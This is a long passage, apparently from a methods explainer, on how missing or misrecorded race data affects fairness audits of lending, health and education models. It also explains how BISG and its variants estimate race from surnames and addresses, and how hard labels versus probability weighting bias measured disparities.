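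In the invented lender's full trial, the false negative rate was 15% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. Suppose the lender asks about race after its decision, and 80% of approved applicants answer but only 40% of refused applicants do, whatever their race. If the auditor drops everyone with a blank field, the rates fall to 8% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 10. The auditor can restore the correct rates by giving a weight of 1.25 (1 / 0.8) to each approved applicant who answered and 2.5 (1 / 0.4) to each refused applicant who answered.

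Now suppose instead that refused Black applicants are especially reluctant to answer, perhaps because they don't trust the lender with the information.

| Applicants who would repay | White, all | White, race recorded | Black, all | Black, race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 680 | 544 | 245 | 204 |
| Refused | 120 | 96 | 105 | 36 |
| False negative rate | 15% | 15% | 30% | 15% |

Dropping the blanks now removes the whole disparity. Weighting by decision doesn't restore it, because it raises both rates to about 20%. The model refused 34% of the creditworthy applicants with a blank field and only 15% of those with a recorded race, so the auditor can tell that the blanks are not completely random but can't tell which group is missing. Filling in the blanks with estimates may not help either. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health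 System* notes that excluding people with missing data and estimating their answers can both introduce bias.

### Missing labels and the choice of a remedy

Some audits also recommend a way to reduce the disparities they find. Tomar tested how often missing labels change that recommendation, using four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, such as predicting whether someone has a job. For each task, an audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one under a fixed rule. One such rule was to pick the option with the smallest gap in error rates among those that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

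Tomar then hid race and sex labels from the training and adjustment steps, leaving between 0% and 80% of them visible. Some runs hid labels at random, and in others members of a majority group were four times as likely as everyone else to keep their labels. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons with the complete data, but it changed in 53.8% of comparisons when Tomar reran the audit with every label present and a different random seed.

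With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. Ties between identical models inflated this figure. Two of the five options need group labels to have any effect, so without labels they produced the same model as ordinary training, and alphabetical order broke the tie. When Tomar counted identical models as one option, the figure fell to 43.7%.

The comparison with reruns is imperfect because each rerun also used different rows of data, while the missing-label runs did not. More importantly, Tomar measured the disparities using the complete labels, so the experiment provides no evidence that an auditor with many blank fields can measure them correctly, which was the difficulty in the lending example. It does show that a changed recommendation means little unless the auditor knows how much recommendations vary between ordinary reruns.

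Tomar proposes that every audit disclose nine items, including this baseline, the number of people with unknown labels, whether some groups lose more labels than others, and how often the worst-off group changes. The last item also needs a baseline. When separate thresholds for each group appeared to harm an intersection, the worst-off intersection had changed in 73.4% of cases, but reruns alone changed it 58.4% of the time.

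### A medical audit with few race records

US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Anterior sells software that either recommends approval or sends the request to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted each disagreement as an error. They took patients' demographic details from the medical documents, which gave a usable race or ethnicity in only 920 cases. To have enough people in each group, they merged the categories into "White" and "Non-white."

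| Groups compared | Cases | Difference in error rates (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Power to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | about 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51+ | 6,786 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | about 100% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 0.1 | −2.6 to 2.8 | 88% |
| Non-white and white | 920 | −0.6 | −4.8 to 3.7 | 51% |

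The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than five percentage points would not matter. They concluded there was no meaningful disparity only if the whole confidence interval fell within that limit and statistical power was at least 80%. This is a better test than checking for a statistically significant gap, because a small sample makes the researchers' test harder to pass. The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status (estimated from insurance type) met both conditions.

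The interval for race also fell within the limit, but the statistical power was too low. The interval extended beyond five points when the researchers adjusted for the insurers' differing guidelines and other patient characteristics. They called the result for race inconclusive, although the estimated difference was about as small as those for sex and age.

That caution is appropriate for other reasons too. Patients whose documents mention race may differ from the other 87%. The "Non-white" category could hide opposite results for Black and Asian patients, and the combined error rate could hide that a group gets more unnecessary reviews but fewer wrongful approvals.

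### 154 students of "unknown" gender

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which students will complete their program, so that advisers can contact those at risk. They used 168,550 student records to build a replica of a public Ontario college's system. The college's data had three gender categories: 83,660 women, 84,736 men and 154 people of "unknown" gender. The last category combined nonbinary students, those who chose "Other" or "Prefer not to say," and those whose gender was missing. It made up 0.09% of the records, which would be far below the 2% cutoff in New York City's hiring rules.

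The test data included only 42 of these students. The published rates imply that 18 of them completed their programs and that the model correctly predicted this for 12, or 67% (confidence interval 43% to 88%). The corresponding rates were 97% for women and 93% for men. The estimate is very imprecise, but the gap is large enough to stand out even with 18 people, and leaving the group out because of its size would have hidden it.

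The gap is harder to interpret. The model may underestimate nonbinary students, or students whose records are incomplete for some other reason, and the college would need to respond differently in each case. Collecting more data under the same label would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which group is affected. "Other" on a race form has the same weakness, since it can combine people who have nothing in common except that the form didn't list their group. Forms should at least distinguish people who declined to answer from people who were never asked.

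The audit also left out whether students were the first in their family to attend college, because the college had this information for only 47% of them. The model still used it to make predictions.

### How often recorded race is wrong

A completed field can also be wrong. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to their census responses. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients and differed from the census for another 8.0%, about one in ten of those with a recorded answer. The two sources disagreed most often for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race, and least often for white, Black and Asian patients.

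Recorded race and ethnicity tend to match parents' answers less often when the categories are more detailed. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's records with the answers of 4,333 parents at three health systems. Under the strictest comparison, between 41% and 78% of the records didn't match. Merging categories lowered this to between 12% and 21%. Merging can therefore hide mistakes in the labels as well as differences between groups, and an auditor who switches to more detailed categories may be using much less accurate data.

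Records are particularly likely to reduce multiracial people to a single category. At a Kansas City children's hospital, 26.8% of 561 patients had two or more races or ethnicities in a survey, but only 11.6% did in their health records, according to *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*. There were 42 American Indian or Alaska Native patients according to the survey, but six according to the records. An audit based on the records would probably have dropped the group as too small.

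Records can also misidentify members of large groups. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with self-reports in which health records correctly identified 83.8% of Hispanic patients and 70.9% of Black patients.

One reason two records may disagree about a patient's race or ethnicity is that clerks sometimes fill in the field themselves, judging by appearance or last name, as *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* describes. But not every disagreement is a mistake. People's answers can change, as they do on the census, and the two forms may have offered different choices.

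Wrong entries do the most damage when a small group is compared with a large one. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 white patients and 100 American Indian patients, and clerks record 1% of the white patients as American Indian but make no other mistakes. The recorded American Indian group will contain 200 people, half of them white. If the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured gap between the groups will be about half the real one. The opposite mistake, recording 1% of the American Indian patients as white, would move only one person and barely change the measured gap.

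Ouyang and colleagues found that missing and conflicting labels affected estimated differences between groups for all 50 health outcomes they examined, especially for smaller groups. For example, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses among Pacific Islanders changed by 24%.

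## How BISG estimates race from a surname and an address

When a dataset doesn't record race, US auditors and regulators often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census statistics on a person's surname and the area where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Marc Elliott and colleagues introduced BISG in 2009 to measure disparities in health care, and lending regulators later adopted it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version the agency used to examine auto loans and other non-mortgage credit.

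### The two census tables

The surname table covers every last name that at least 100 people gave in a census. For each name, it lists the percentage of people with that name in each of six groups: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, multiracial, and Hispanic. Hispanic people of any race appear only under Hispanic. In the 2000 census table, 73% of people named Smith are White and 22% are Black.

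The newest table, in the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), has about 156,600 surnames. These are 2% of the 7.8 million different surnames that The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S.* reports for 2020, but about 90% of Americans have one of them. The 2010 table had 162,254 surnames and also covered about 90% of Americans, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023).

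The second table lists the number of people of each group in each small area. The CFPB matched each address to a census block group, a small cluster of neighboring blocks, and used the census counts of adults there. If an address was too vague to match, the CFPB used its ZIP code. Census counts also include people recorded as "Some other race," which the surname table lacks. The CFPB used a statistical procedure to divide these people among the six groups, so the neighborhood figures are also partly estimates.

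### Combining the name and the place

BISG uses the neighborhood counts to work out what share of each group's national population lives in the area. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

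P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in the area. The denominator sums over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of the people with a surname are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. The person lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 200,000 White Americans, 6 in every 200,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 200,000 others. Only the ratio of 1 to 6 to 2 affects the result:

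| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Relative likelihood of living in the area | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Product | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total (2.6) | 23% | 69% | 8% |

P(g | r) is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the area's racial makeup. If the country has 200 million White people, 40 million Black people and 100 million others, this area has 1,000 White residents, 1,200 Black residents and 1,000 others, so 38% of its residents are Black. Using the area's makeup in place of P(g | r) would lower the person's probability of being Black from 69% to 34%. This would count the country's larger White population twice, because the surname percentages already reflect it.

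An auditor can use these probabilities directly, so that two people who each have a 50% chance of being Black add one to the estimated number of Black applicants. The auditor can instead assign each person to a single group, called a hard label. This is usually the most likely group, or any group whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%.

### When surname and location are not independent

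The exact calculation would need the share of people of race r *with surname s* who live in the area. The census tables don't provide this, so BISG uses the share of all people of race r who live there. The two shares are equal only if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, knowing someone's surname doesn't help predict where they live.

This is often untrue. Xin and colleagues point out that people may live near relatives with the same surname. Groups within a racial category can also have different surnames and live in different places, as Dasanaike and Imai note of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026).

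Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Asian, all of them Vietnamese, and the other 60% are White. If a neighborhood has equal shares of the country's White and Asian populations, BISG leaves the estimate at 40% Asian. But if the neighborhood also has five times that share of the country's Vietnamese Americans, the correct figure is 0.4 × 5 / (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1), or 77%. In a neighborhood whose Asian residents are mostly Korean, the BISG estimate would be too high.

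In Florida and North Carolina, the problem seems small on average. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) represented voters' names as numbers and compared them across counties. Within each racial group, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names, beyond what chance would produce. But comparing counties can't detect relatives who live on the same street, and the error can be large for one Vietnamese neighborhood even when the average is small.

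### Surnames missing from the table

About one American in ten has a surname that is too rare for the table. The CFPB's 2014 test lost 12% of its 216,798 mortgage applications, mainly because it left these people out. Elliott and colleagues kept them, using census totals to estimate the racial makeup of everyone with an unlisted name. Typical software instead assigns these people the national racial makeup. The surname then cancels out of the formula, and the estimate is the racial makeup of the area. In the worked example, such a person would get probabilities of 31% White, 38% Black and 31% other.

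The surname table leaves out rare surnames, and its coverage differs by race. Appel, Borden and colleagues report in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing* that the table covers 97% of Black Americans but only 86% of Asian Americans. Among two million voters in Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that Hispanic people made up 10% of those with listed surnames and 31% of those without. For Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG did barely better than a classifier with no information about the person.

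Some of these failures are avoidable. Half of the twelve unlisted surnames that Dasanaike and Imai give as examples are double names, such as Martinez-Vega. The CFPB handled double names by looking up the first part and, if it wasn't listed, the second.

### How accurate the estimates are

Elliott and colleagues tested BISG on people enrolled in a national health plan, and the CFPB tested it on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Both datasets included people's recorded race. The table gives the correlation between the estimated probability of belonging to each group and the recorded group, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

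| Group | BISG, health plan | BISG, mortgages | Surname only, mortgages | Address only, mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Hispanic | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

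The surname provides most of the information for Hispanic and Asian applicants, and adding the address helps only a little. For Black applicants, the address is more informative than the surname, so BISG depends heavily on residential segregation to identify them and works less well for those who live in mostly White areas.

BISG is better at ranking people than at labeling them. If the CFPB picked one Black applicant and one other applicant at random, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. But 40% of Black applicants had a probability of being Black below 50%, and 12% had one below 10%. Only 39% of Black applicants had a probability above 80% for their own group, compared with 65% of Hispanic and 73% of Asian applicants. If the CFPB had assigned applicants to a group only when their probability was above 80%, it would have counted 25% fewer Hispanic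 applicants than there were.

BISG performs very poorly for the two smallest groups. It assigned 238 of the 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants a probability below 10% of belonging to that group. Six applicants had a probability above 80% of belonging to it, and five of them were White. None of the 741 multiracial applicants had a probability above 60% of being multiracial.

The probabilities can also be systematically too high or too low, because the census tables describe the whole population. Mortgage applicants are more likely to be White than their neighbors, and BISG estimated that 7.5% of the applicants were Black when the true figure was 6.2%.

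In some southern states, people give their race when they register to vote, so researchers can compare it with the BISG estimate. Argyle and Barber (2024) found that BISG mislabeled about 15% of Florida voters overall but about a third of Black voters, according to Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*. BISG often labeled members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods "White."

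Chalavadi and colleagues ran a larger test on 981,288 voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Of the non-White voters for whom BISG gave an estimate, it labeled 28.0% as White. The researchers report 17.8% for a competing model that their company developed. They also retracted an earlier figure of 41.8% for BISG because it came from a different experiment. About 65% of the voters in their data were White, so an overall accuracy of 85% is only about 20 percentage points better than labeling everyone White.

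Assigning each person to their most likely group is less accurate than using the probabilities, even for simple counts. When Chasalow and colleagues labeled Florida voters this way, the estimated White share was 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead gave errors of 1.4 and 0.8 points.

### Whose names mislead

The formula is most likely to be wrong about people whose surnames are more common in another group. Many Black Americans have surnames that are common among White Americans, partly because slaveholders forced their own names on people they enslaved. The formula gives a Black person named Smith a probability above 50% of being Black only if the share of the Black population living in that person's area is at least 3.5 times the share of every other group living there.

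Marriage can have a stronger effect. An Asian woman who takes the surname Smith joins a group that is 0.4% Asian. In the CFPB's example, which treats all of California as one area to simplify the arithmetic, BISG gives her a 1.65% chance of being Asian. To reach 50%, she would have to live in an area whose share of the Asian population was about 250 times its share of every other group. Filipinos with Spanish surnames face a similar problem, because the surname suggests they are Hispanic and only the address can correct the estimate.

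### Fixes for particular faults

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product in the BISG formula by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f, and then divides by the new total. Suppose the person in the worked example has a first name that is ten times as common among White people, and five times as common among others, as among Black people. The products for White, Black and other become 6, 1.8 and 1. The probability of being White rises from 23% to 68%, the probability of being Black falls from 69% to 20%, and the probability of being in another group rises from 8% to 11%.

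Voicu, who proposed BIFSG in 2018, tested it on about 279,000 mortgage applications. Chalavadi and colleagues report that BIFSG raised the correlation for Black applicants from 0.71 to 0.75, the largest gain for any group. Voicu had to take the racial makeup of first names from mortgage data because national figures weren't available until April 2026, when the Census Bureau released *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

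BIFSG also requires the stronger assumption that first names, surnames and locations are all independent given race. Vietnamese first names tend to go with Vietnamese surnames, so the formula counts two closely related clues as separate evidence and can assign too high a probability to one race.

Census tables sometimes show no members of a racial or ethnic group in a block where some live, because the census missed them, they moved in later, or the Census Bureau altered the count to protect privacy. Standard BISG multiplies by that zero, so it gives a person named Hernandez a zero probability of being Hispanic if the table shows no Hispanic residents in their block. In 2022, Imai and colleagues published fully Bayesian BISG, which treats the counts as measurements that may be wrong, so a zero no longer rules a group out. They also added first, middle and last names from the voter files of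 six southern states. Appel and colleagues report that these changes significantly improved the estimates, especially for minorities.

Greengard and Gelman's calibrated version of BISG uses raking, which adjusts the estimates until their totals match known figures from another source. If the probabilities for a state's voters imply that 12% are Black but a survey shows 15%, raking raises the voters' probabilities of being Black and lowers their probabilities of belonging to other groups. In tests on voters in Florida and North Carolina, standard BISG severely underestimated minority populations in the larger counties, and the calibrated version did not. Calibration partly corrects for BISG's assumption that surname and address are independent within each racial group. But it requires the racial makeup of the population being studied, which a lender usually doesn't know for its applicants.

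Dasanaike and Imai estimate the racial makeup of rare surnames that the census table doesn't list. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar names get similar numbers. They trained a neural network on the listed surnames to predict racial makeup from a surname's embedding, then applied it to the unlisted ones. They also trained a version on the full names of two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina.

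They tested these versions on other voters, comparing the estimated and actual makeup of each census tract (a neighborhood larger than a block group). For Hispanic voters in North Carolina with unlisted surnames, the typical error fell from 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG to 9.6 with surname embeddings and 3.0 with full names. In Florida, the full-name version reduced the error only from 8.1 to 5.3, probably because Florida has a larger share of Hispanic voters than the states used for training. The gains were much smaller across all voters, since most have listed surnames.

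Embeddings may also reduce the mistakes that BISG makes in affluent neighborhoods. Dasanaike and Imai found that embeddings weakened the link between income and error, and argue that a lack of information about rare names largely caused that link. But their main test of this covered only voters with unlisted surnames, so it can't explain why BISG mislabels a wealthy Black person named Smith.

### Estimating race from lists of names

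All these variants need a table of names by race, which few countries publish and which the United States publishes only for broad groups. List-powered BISG, the method that Chasalow and colleagues propose, replaces the table with a list of typical surnames for each group. It works as follows:

1. A researcher compiles the lists or asks a language model for them. Chasalow and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and kept up to 1,000 surnames for each group.
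2. A neural network uses embeddings to score how closely each name in the data resembles the names on each list.
3. An algorithm sorts names with similar scores into clusters.
4. The researcher compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives, and uses the pattern to estimate how common the cluster is within each group.
5. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the racial makeup of the person's area.

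The fourth step makes the census surname table unnecessary. Suppose one area is 10% Asian and 3% of its residents have names in a certain cluster, while a second area is 50% Asian and 11% of its residents have such names. If Asian people are equally likely to have these names in both areas, and the same is true of everyone else, the rates must be 21% for Asian people and 1% for others. A resident of the first area with one of these names then has a 0.1 × 0.21 / 0.03 = 70% chance of being Asian.

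This version needs a weaker independence assumption than standard BISG. It allows Hispanic people in one county to have mostly Mexican surnames and those in another to have mostly Cuban ones, as long as the same share of each county's Hispanic residents falls into each cluster.

The method can also estimate narrower groups, such as Korean and Vietnamese, when the census gives only the number of Asian residents. It counts how many people in each area have a name on each list, then scales up the counts to allow for people whose names are on neither.

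| | People with a listed Korean name | People with a listed Vietnamese name | All Asian residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 100 | 80 | 300 |
| Area B | 50 | 240 | 400 |

If every Asian resident is Korean or Vietnamese, multiplying the Korean counts by 2 and the Vietnamese counts by 1.25 gives the correct total in both areas. Area A therefore has 200 Korean and 100 Vietnamese residents, and area B has 100 and 300. This works only if nobody outside a group has a name on its list and the list covers the same share of the group in every area.

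### Tests in Florida, the 1900 census and Lebanon

Chasalow and colleagues first compared their method with standard BISG on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. Their method nearly matched standard BISG for White voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida. It did worse for Black and Asian voters because the language model chose many names that other groups share. For example, the Asian list included "Lee", but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on that list were Asian.

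The second test used all 75.8 million records of the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately. The researchers gave the method only the number of Asian residents in each county. They measured average precision, which is close to 1 when nearly all members of a group have higher estimated probabilities of belonging to it than everyone else. Average precision was 0.52 for Chinese people and 0.72 for Japanese people, almost the same as when the method used the true number of each group in every county. Estimates from the county alone scored 0.12 and 0.37.

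This is strong evidence that the method can separate groups inside a census category, even though 81% of the people with a name on the Chinese list were not Asian. But the highest probabilities were overestimates. Of the people assigned about a 97% probability of being Japanese, only 73% were. The test was also easier than a modern audit would be, because nearly all Asian Americans in 1900 belonged to one of two groups with very different surnames. Nobody has yet shown that the method can distinguish Korean from Vietnamese loan applicants.

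In Lebanon, Chasalow and colleagues estimated the religious sect of 3.66 million registered voters. Average precision was above 0.94 for Sunni, Shia and Druze voters, but only 0.55 for Roman Catholics, whose surnames are also common in larger Christian sects. Lebanon's last census was in 1932, so the researchers took each town's sectarian makeup from the voter file itself, information that someone who needed to estimate sect would usually not have.

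Names can also indicate a different category from the one the researcher wants. Of the voters with an estimated 98% or so chance of being Armenian Orthodox, 75% were. Most of the rest were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because the list identified Armenian surnames, not denominations.

### The limits set by the census categories

BISG can return only the categories in its source tables. Even if it made no mistakes, it would label both the Korean and the Vietnamese applicants in the invented lender's file "Asian" and a Lebanese applicant "White." It can classify a Black Dominican as Hispanic or Black, but not both. Better statistical methods can't solve this, because the tables contain no information that distinguishes these groups.

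List-powered BISG relaxes this limit for groups with distinctive names. It is much less useful for groups that share names, such as people of English and Irish descent, and unless the lists are very good, it still requires data on where at least the broader groups live. Whoever chooses the groups and writes the lists may also leave out the same people the census does.

The Census Bureau (2024) announced plans to use the new combined race and ethnicity question in the 2030 census. That could have provided a surname table with a Middle Eastern or North African column. In 2026 the Bureau proposed to stop asking about race in that census, which would mean no new surname table by race.

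BISG would keep working for a while. In 2014, the CFPB was still using surnames from the 2000 census and neighborhood counts from 2010. But the estimates would become less accurate as people moved and new surnames spread, particularly for Asian Americans, whose surnames have been growing fastest.

If the American Community Survey still asks about race, it could update the neighborhood counts, though less precisely. It would be a poor replacement for the surname table, which includes names held by as few as 100 people, because a survey of 1% of the population would include, on average, only one person with a name that rare. List-powered BISG wouldn't need new surname data, but it would have to use either the survey or aging 2020 counts to estimate where each group lives.

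## How errors in inferred race change the measured disparity

A method for inferring race can classify nearly everyone correctly and still lead an auditor to mismeasure a disparity. In the earlier hospital example, the clerks recorded race correctly for 99% of patients, but their mistakes halved the measured gap between white and American Indian patients.

Errors in inferred race can shrink or enlarge the measured gap, depending on which people the method misclassifies. The gap shrinks if those people are typical of their own racial group. It can grow if, for example, the method labels the richest Black loan applicants as white.

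### How hard labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants in one neighborhood, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor gives each applicant a hard label. Of the people labeled white, 15% are actually Black, and of the people labeled Black, 25% are actually white. The auditor then measures these approval rates:

- Labeled white: 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67%
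- Labeled Black: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%

The measured gap is 12 points. Chasalow and colleagues derive the general formula for two groups:

measured gap − true gap = −(true gap) × (e₁ + e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people in the two labeled groups who were placed there wrongly. If these are 15% and 25%, the gap shrinks by 40%, or 8 points. In the hospital example they are 0% and 50%, so the gap is halved.

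The formula holds only if the outcome is unrelated to the name among people of the same race in the same area. The lender would have to approve Black applicants with typically white surnames as often as other Black applicants. Under this condition, hard labels shrink the measured gap even if the auditor knows everyone's exact group probability. They can't reverse it, because most people with each label belong to that group. If the condition fails, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

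### How neighborhoods can enlarge it

Audits usually cover many neighborhoods, and richer ones tend to have both higher approval rates and more white residents. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect with an extreme example. A lender approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighborhood and none of the 100 from a poor one. The rich neighborhood's applicants include 70 people from an advantaged racial group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and the poor neighborhood's numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points.

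An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses would label everyone in the rich neighborhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. The measured approval rates would be 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The 30 disadvantaged applicants who got loans all live in the rich neighborhood, so the auditor would count their approvals toward the advantaged group.

Auditors often label only the people whose group probability exceeds a threshold and drop everyone else. The choice of threshold can then change the result. Suppose a lender treats neighbors equally but approves more people in some neighborhoods than in others:

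| Neighborhood | Black applicants | White applicants | Approval rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 40% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The true approval rates are 52% for Black applicants and 71% for white applicants, a gap of 19 points. With a threshold of 50%, the auditor labels everyone in A and B as Black and everyone in C as white, and measures a gap of 30 points. With a threshold of 75%, neighborhood B drops out of the audit and the measured gap grows to 40 points. The higher threshold moves the measured gap further from the true one, even though the labels are more accurate, because the only applicants still labeled Black are those in A, the neighborhood with the lowest approval rate.

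### Weighting by group probabilities

Chen and colleagues propose using the group probabilities directly. The estimated approval rate for Black applicants is the sum of approved applicants' probabilities of being Black, divided by the same sum for all applicants. In the three neighborhoods above, this gives the correct gap of 19 points.

Weighting has its own bias. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate for group r is

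estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(R = r), D | Z)] / P(R = r)

R is an applicant's true race, D is the decision (1 for approval), and Z is the information used to infer race, such as surname and address. The term 1(R = r) equals 1 for members of group r and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if, among applicants with the same Z, the lender approves members of group r more often than other applicants. E averages the covariance over all applicants, and P(R = r) is the share of applicants who belong to group r.

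The table uses the rich and poor neighborhoods again, now with white applicants as the advantaged group. The approval rates in the second row come from another of Chen and colleagues' examples, and the other two rows are invented.

| Approval rates (rich neighborhood, poor neighborhood) | True gap | Weighting | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 75%, 25%; Black 75%, 25% | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
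| White 70%, 20%; Black 80%, 30% | 10 points | 18 points | 46 points |
| White 80%, 30%; Black 70%, 20% | 30 points | 22 points | 54 points |

In the last row, the covariance for white applicants is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in each neighborhood. Half of all applicants are white, so weighting lowers their estimated approval rate by 0.021 / 0.5, or 4.2 points. It raises the estimated rate for Black applicants by the same amount, which shrinks the estimated gap from 30 points to about 22.

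Weighting gives a similar answer in all three rows because it assigns everyone in a neighborhood that neighborhood's average approval rate. This captures the difference between neighborhoods but misses most of the difference between neighbors. Weighting therefore overstates the gap when a lender favors Black applicants over their white neighbors and understates it when the lender does the opposite. This is a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination, because auditors can barely distinguish a lender that treats Black applicants worse than their neighbors from one that treats them better.

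The bias disappears if people with the same Z have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Chen and colleagues point out that an auditor of a machine learning model can guarantee this by including all the model's inputs in Z, because Z then determines the decision. BISG doesn't meet this condition for a typical lending model, since it ignores inputs such as income and credit history.

### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

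Chen and colleagues examined which errors dominate in practice, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' race. The public records leave out surnames, so the researchers inferred race only from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract.

Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimated rate was roughly right for white applicants but too low for the other two groups. This was mainly because lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants at lower rates in tracts where those groups were concentrated, and the people whom hard labels identified as Black or Hispanic were mostly in those tracts.

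Weighting understated both gaps because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants, as in the last row of the table.

The overstatement from hard labels grew as the researchers raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, which also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold gave a more accurate estimate only because two opposite errors offset each other more closely, so it might not do better elsewhere. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, whose neighborhoods were more mixed, hard labels could overstate or understate the disparity. An auditor without the true labels can't tell which threshold is most accurate.

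Chen and colleagues argue that the same mechanism largely explains why hard labels from BISG have overstated disparities in other studies. That is plausible because BISG also relies on location. But surnames identify many Hispanic and Asian applicants wherever they live, so BISG labels probably overstate disparities for those groups by less than the labels in this test did.

### Inferred race in a regression

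Auditors often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues give a formula for how mislabeling mixes the groups' true effects, on average, when the regression contains no other variables:

estimated effect for label j = Σ (share of people labeled j who belong to group k) × (true effect for group k)

The researchers tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They inferred each voter's race with BIFSG and assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. All the premiums were for a hypothetical driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. BIFSG labeled 81% of the voters correctly. Of those it labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white.

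The table shows how much more per month each group paid than white voters did. For the middle column, the researchers isolated the effect of mixing by replacing each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported race.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
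| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing alone shrinks every gap. The people labeled Black would pay an average of only $2.08 more than white voters do, because many of them are white. The people labeled white would pay an average of 37 cents more than white voters do, because some of them belong to groups with higher premiums. The measured gap between the two labeled groups would be $1.71, well below the true $2.66.

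With the actual premiums, however, the gap for voters labeled Black was $3.42, which is 29% too large. BIFSG made more mistakes in ZIP codes whose racial makeup was furthest from the state average, and those ZIP codes also had unusual premiums. After adjusting for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty, and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

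The data exaggerate the importance of place because two neighbors of the same age and sex always have the same premium. If an insurer charged Black customers more than their white neighbors, the pattern would differ, and the mixing of people of different races within the inferred groups might matter more than place.

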